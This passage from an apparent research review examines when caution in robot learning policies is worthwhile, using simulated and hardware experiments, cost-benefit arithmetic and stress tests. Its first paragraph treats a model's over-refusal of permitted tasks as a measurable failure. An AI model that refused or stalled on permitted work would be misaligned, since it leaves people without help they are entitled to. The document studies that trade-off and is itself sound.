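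Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they commit to a task. On a forbidden task in simulation, inserting an object into a power outlet, two models succeeded in 34% and 36% of episodes. The first committed in 62% of episodes and the second in 46%, so the first failed at the last moment much more often. The team's summary of refusal training gives commitment rates only for forbidden tasks. They would also be useful for permitted tasks, where a fall in attempts or commitments would be the clearest sign of over-refusal.

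### When a timeout is the better failure

Counting timeouts and collisions as equally bad would also be misleading, because in most settings a collision is worse. A collision may injure a person or destroy the robot, whereas someone can usually get a timed-out robot moving again. Some stalls do cause harm, such as when robotaxis block an intersection.

How much worse than a timeout a collision must be for the constrained policy to be the better choice depends on what happens after a failure. If a timeout has a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of c, then among the simulated policies with the halved speed bonus, the constrained policy's total penalty per hundred trips is 43.5 + 7.4c and that of the fast policy alone is 1.3 + 15.5c. If nobody repeats failed trips, the constrained policy is better when a collision is more than about five times as bad as a timeout. If someone repeats every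 failed trip until it succeeds, the threshold rises to about 25 times, because the constrained robot needs many more attempts. The shielded policy is better than the constrained one at any value of c, since it has fewer collisions and fewer timeouts.

Counting collisions may also understate the constrained policy's safety, because its collisions are probably gentler. The table from He and colleagues doesn't list impact speeds, but if each policy collided at the average speed of its successful runs, a 12 kg robot would carry about 8 joules of kinetic energy into a collision under the constrained policy and 25 joules under the fast one. Multiplying by the number of collisions per success gives 1.1 joules of impact per completed trip for the constrained policy, 4.7 for the fast policy alone and 0.7 for the shielded one. By this measure the constraint does improve safety, but the shield improves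 it more and sacrifices far fewer completed trips.

Hardware results also don't distinguish mild collisions from serious ones. Zhong and colleagues note that some of their robot's failures were only mild contact with an obstacle, yet each counted as a failed trial. The energy-based safety cost that As and colleagues used for their race car avoids this, because it is lower for a light touch than for a crash at full speed.

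## Experiments that relax caution on the real robot

The most direct way to test whether a robot's caution is useful is to reduce it on the physical robot and count the accidents. If the robot completes more tasks with no more accidents, the caution was unnecessary under those conditions, whereas a rise in accidents means it was providing a safety margin.

Few researchers have cleanly tested the effect of relaxing caution on a real robot. When one team stopped penalizing a KUKA arm for safety violations, the arm sped up and ran into its joint limits. But a model race car roughly doubled its reward without exceeding its safety budget. Other robots also improved when they kept training after transfer, but mostly because the training corrected errors left over from simulation.

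### An arm that kept learning after transfer

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that wide randomization produces "robust but inefficient" policies. They trained a policy in simulation with wide randomization, then let it keep learning on a physical KUKA arm. As in the 2022 randomization study, the arm used two joints to reach and hold a target, and the policy was penalized at every step for the arm's distance from the target.

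Unlike that study, this one keeps reward and safety separate. If a joint reaches its safety limit, the trial ends and adds a safety cost equal to the distance from the target times the number of steps left. One network learns to predict future reward, and another, the safety critic, learns to predict future safety cost. When the safety cost is well above the cost limit, training only reduces the cost, and when it is well below, training only increases the reward. In a band around the cost limit, training does both, and if the two aims conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each change that works against the other.

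A second component protects what the policy learned in simulation by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ/2) × sum of F_i(ρ_i − ρ̃_i)²

Here ρ̃_i is a weight in the policy network at the end of simulated training, and ρ_i is its current value. F_i measures how strongly the policy's choice of actions depended on that weight in the randomized simulation. With λ = 1, as in this study, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss if F_i is 4, but only 0.0002 if F_i is 0.04. The policy can therefore adapt to the real arm mainly by changing weights that had little effect on its actions in simulation.

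On the physical arm, the team cut the cost limit to 10% of its value in simulation, so this method made the policy more cautious about its joints. The arm trained on four targets in turn, with ten updates of ten trials for each target. That is at most 17 minutes of motion per target. The team compared five strategies, each with five random seeds:

| Training on the real arm | Safety cost counts | Penalty for forgetting | Result |
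|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Hit joint limits on some targets |
| Reward only | No | No | Slightly better reward, but overshot and kept hitting limits |
| Reward only, with the penalty | No | Yes | Same problem |
| Reward and safety | Yes | No | Lower cost and fast adaptation, but worse on other targets |
| Reward and safety, with the penalty | Yes | Yes | Lower cost and slower adaptation, with little loss on other targets |

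The last strategy was the only one to improve the combined score across all four targets.

Training for reward alone is the closest thing here to relaxing caution, and harm rose. The scoring may have exaggerated this effect, because without the safety cost an arm can score higher by hitting a joint limit than by staying near its target. An arm that hovers 2 cm from the target for the last 60 steps loses 1.2 points, since each step subtracts the distance in meters. An arm that hits a joint limit just before those steps ends the trial and loses nothing more. The safety cost normally cancels this advantage.

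With the strict cost limit, the arm slowed down as it approached a target, or avoided the target because it was close to the second joint's limit. This lowered the safety cost but also reduced the gain in reward. The avoidance could be over-caution if the arm was able to reach that target safely. The team tested only a very strict limit and no limit, so to find out, they would have to raise the cost limit in steps on the real arm.

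Josifovski and colleagues also tested the full method on a harder task, in which the arm used all seven joints to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand. The arm made 100 practice attempts with the box in one position. The comparison includes a simulator adjusted to resemble the real arm.

| Grasping, before / after practice | Reward per step | Safety cost per step | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted simulator | 0.155 / 0.163 | 0.1 / 0 | 20% / 40% |
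| Physical arm | 0.126 / 0.154 | 0.1 / 0 | 20% / 60% |

Each collision adds 100 points to the cost, so a cost of 0.1 per step means about one collision in every two and a half full-length trials. The success rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests one test per random seed. If so, the physical arm went from one success in five tests to three in five, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The team did not loosen the safety limit in this task either, so relaxed caution cannot explain the improvement.

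### A race car that outgrew its cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, came closer to a real relaxation test. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a cautious policy in reserve while a bolder one learns on the robot. Before each action, it calculates

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a)

where t is the number of steps taken and γ is the discount factor. Q(s, a) is the predicted safety cost of taking action a in state s and following the cautious policy from then on. It includes a surcharge for uncertainty in the model that the algorithm has learned from real data. If the total is below the safety budget, the robot takes the bold action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

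Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already used 3, and the predicted cost is 4 plus a surcharge of 4. Ignoring the discount, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. If more driving data reduces the surcharge to 1, the total in the same situation is 8 and the bold policy continues. SOOPER therefore works like a safety filter that loosens as the robot collects data. In simulation, the cautious policy took over less often as training progressed.

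The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The safety cost depended on impact energy, as in the SPiDR test, and leaving the arena added to it. Over five training runs, the car's reward roughly doubled compared with the cautious policy from simulation, and the cost stayed within budget throughout. A second experiment started with a cautious policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding its budget.

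This is good evidence that some of the original caution was unnecessary on that course. It does not show that harm stayed the same, because the cost could have risen from 10% to 90% of the budget and still met the limit. The reward combines progress toward the goal, time spent there and smooth control, so the car may have arrived sooner, arrived more often or steered better.

On a similar car, the slower and more cautious SPiDR policy had scored better than its baseline, but neither had learned from real driving. Caution may be worth keeping until a robot has data of its own. The initial level of caution may matter less. In one simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started with policies at three levels of caution, and all three runs reached the best achievable performance within budget.

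### Robots that improved for other reasons

Further training on the real robot changes more than its caution. *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three machines. The Franka arm found and approached a cube but often failed to lift it. The team attributes this mainly to errors in simulated contact and camera images, though it might look like reluctance on video. After about ten minutes of further training, the arm succeeded almost every time. The race car was not cautious enough at first and often overshot its parking place.

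For the third machine, a Unitree Go1, the team deliberately restricted the speeds its policy practiced in simulation to leave room for improvement on the robot. The policy did improve, but the team had limited it for the demonstration rather than for safety. The main results also give only reward, without a separate count of violations, so they cannot show how the improvement affected safety.

The same experiments show how a relaxation test can mislead. The network that estimates future reward can greatly overestimate the value of actions in states that were rare in simulation. The policy then shifts toward those actions, and the robot can lose skills it had before. When the team updated the policy as often as this network and at the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved. Updating the policy once for every 20 updates of the network, at a lower learning rate, made training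 stable. If a robot falls more often after its safety limit is relaxed and it is retrained, the cause could be unstable learning rather than the relaxed limit. Retraining a second copy under the old limit would help to distinguish the two.

A slow robot can also speed up in the real world without any visible increase in harm. In *SHOES* (2026), a legged robot told to walk backward reached only 0.15 m/s, half the commanded speed. After the team put shoes on the robot and continued training, it walked backward faster than it had barefoot. Over 30,000 training steps, the robot needed no emergency intervention and never crossed its safety boundary. The slow walk was a transfer failure, but the experiment does not show that caution caused it.

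*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a similar improvement in a full-size race car on an oval track. As the team added real driving data in stages, failures became rarer. By the fourth stage, the car succeeded in every episode, and its best time and average speed had improved. Better knowledge of the car improved both speed and reliability, so the experiment showed no trade-off between them.

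Another approach keeps the caution but moves it out of the main policy. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) trained a physical Unitree Go2 to jump by freezing the original policy and training only a small add-on network. When the robot tilted too far, a separate, intentionally conservative recovery policy returned it to standing. In 60 minutes, the jumping reward rose from −19 to −7, compared with about −15 when they retrained the whole network with the same protection.

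For the jump, the table by Daneshmand and colleagues lists an average of 2 failures per training run with the add-on and 17.5 with full retraining, but their text gives 27 for full retraining. It is unclear whether these counts come from the robot or from simulation. Their results do not test their claim that randomization makes policies overly conservative, because they describe the starting policy in their safety comparison as intentionally fragile.

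### Narrowing the simulation with real data

Engineers can also remove caution before deployment by using real data to narrow the randomization ranges. *PIN-WM* (2025) attributes many conservative, weaker policies to ranges far wider than the conditions the real robot will meet. He and Xu describe two older methods that adjust the ranges automatically. SimOpt (2019) changes them until simulated runs match recordings of the real robot. BayRn (2021) searches for the ranges that produce the policy that scores best on the real robot.

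Both methods depend on the conditions the robot encounters during data collection. If it drives only on dry floors, SimOpt may drop slippery floors from the simulation, and BayRn favors whichever policy does best on dry ones. The robot may become faster because the engineers have removed a safety margin that wasn't necessary in their tests.

One safer way to narrow the ranges is to account for dependencies between parameters, as Lee recommends. For example, a heavy load on a robot's back also raises its center of mass, so a simulator that varies the two independently will include robots that cannot exist. Removing those combinations reduces the caution without discarding rare but real conditions.

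For SPiDR, As and colleagues recommend lowering the penalty gradually. This is a relaxation test, because the engineer sees how harm changes on the real robot at each step. Like other relaxation tests, it can only measure the harm that occurs under the test conditions.

### What a tidy laboratory can hide

The main objection to these experiments is that a laboratory rarely has the conditions that justify a safety margin. If the floor is wet in 1% of real trips, 50 trips chosen at random have about a 60% chance of including no wet floor, and in a laboratory that is always dry the chance is 100%. A relaxed policy could therefore pass every test and still be more dangerous in use than the cautious policy it replaced.

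Even the rates of ordinary accidents are hard to compare in small experiments. Researchers would need about 1,100 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Counting smaller, more frequent harms makes the comparison easier.

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested a physical stair-climbing robot on a fixed staircase and counted how often its lower legs struck a step. The baseline policy had collisions in 33 of 50 trials, while a policy trained to prioritize safety had none. Both policies received the same speed command, so the safer one did not need a slower command to avoid collisions. Fifty trials were enough to show the difference in collisions, but not to show that the safer policy falls less often.

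Researchers have to create rare dangerous conditions on purpose. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) did this in simulation with a Franka arm that had to reach past two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars' thickness or exact position. One version lost points only for a collision, and its closest distance to a pillar was 9.6 mm. The other, which also lost points for coming near a pillar, kept 47.9 mm away and took a path about 19% longer.

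The extra distance helped when the pillars were wider than those used in training. Hao increased their radius from 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining either policy. The cautious policy still reached its goal without a collision in more than 88% of trials, while the bolder one did so in fewer than 10%. The 25 mm increase was more than the bolder policy's clearance but well within the cautious policy's.

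Whether the longer path is worthwhile depends on how often thick pillars appear. On the thickest ones, the margin prevents at least 78 failures per hundred trips. Suppose one failure is as bad as having to make ten extra successful trips, the drawback of a longer path is proportional to its length, and the two versions do equally well on thin pillars. The 19% longer path is then worthwhile if thick pillars appear in more than about 2.4% of trips. If one failure is as bad as a hundred extra trips, the threshold falls to about 0.24%.

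### Stress tests with both policies

The clearest hardware example is the slippery-floor experiment by Lin and colleagues. In ten trials of the fast policy, their filter prevented one collision on the normal floor but eight on the slippery one. Had they tested only on the normal floor, the filter would have seemed almost useless.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) made a similar comparison with a physical quadruped in a facility that imitates lunar terrain. The team trained one policy without randomization, one with varied friction and one with varied slopes. All three did well in an easier test. When the robot walked across the side of an incline, the friction-trained policy fell in some trials, and the policy without randomization, which had trained only on flat ground, evidently did poorly. The slope-trained policy could cross uneven terrain, and later walked over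 inclined planks and grassy hills.

Not every stress test includes both a cautious policy and a relaxed one:

| Study | Stress | Robot | Cautious and relaxed policies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Slippery floor | Physical | Yes, filter on and off |
| *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* | Side of an incline | Physical | Yes, with and without randomization |
| Zhong and colleagues | Load, wet slope, slippery floor | Physical | Partly, since the constrained policy also adapts differently |
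| Cha and colleagues | Heavy feet, soft mat | Physical | No, two kinds of training disturbance |
| Hao | Thicker pillars | Simulated | Yes, with and without the penalty for coming near |
| Wendl and colleagues | Random errors in the robot's actions | Simulated | No, only the policy that kept learning |

None of the physical comparisons in the table covers a push or a failed sensor, where slowness could matter a great deal. If a camera stops working for half a second, a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 1.5 m without a new image, while one moving at 1 m/s travels 0.5 m. Trials with a working camera would not show the benefit of that shorter distance. Researchers could test for it by dropping camera frames at random moments while the robot approaches a soft obstacle under each policy.

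The severity of the stress also matters. If Hao had increased the pillars' radius by 60 mm, both policies would probably have failed, and the cautious one would have seemed to have no useful margin. Lee advises testing policies under normal conditions and also with physical settings, sensor conditions and delays that were absent from training. To choose realistic stress levels, a team could record how wet the floors get at the robot's future work site, how heavy the loads are there and how often images fail to arrive.
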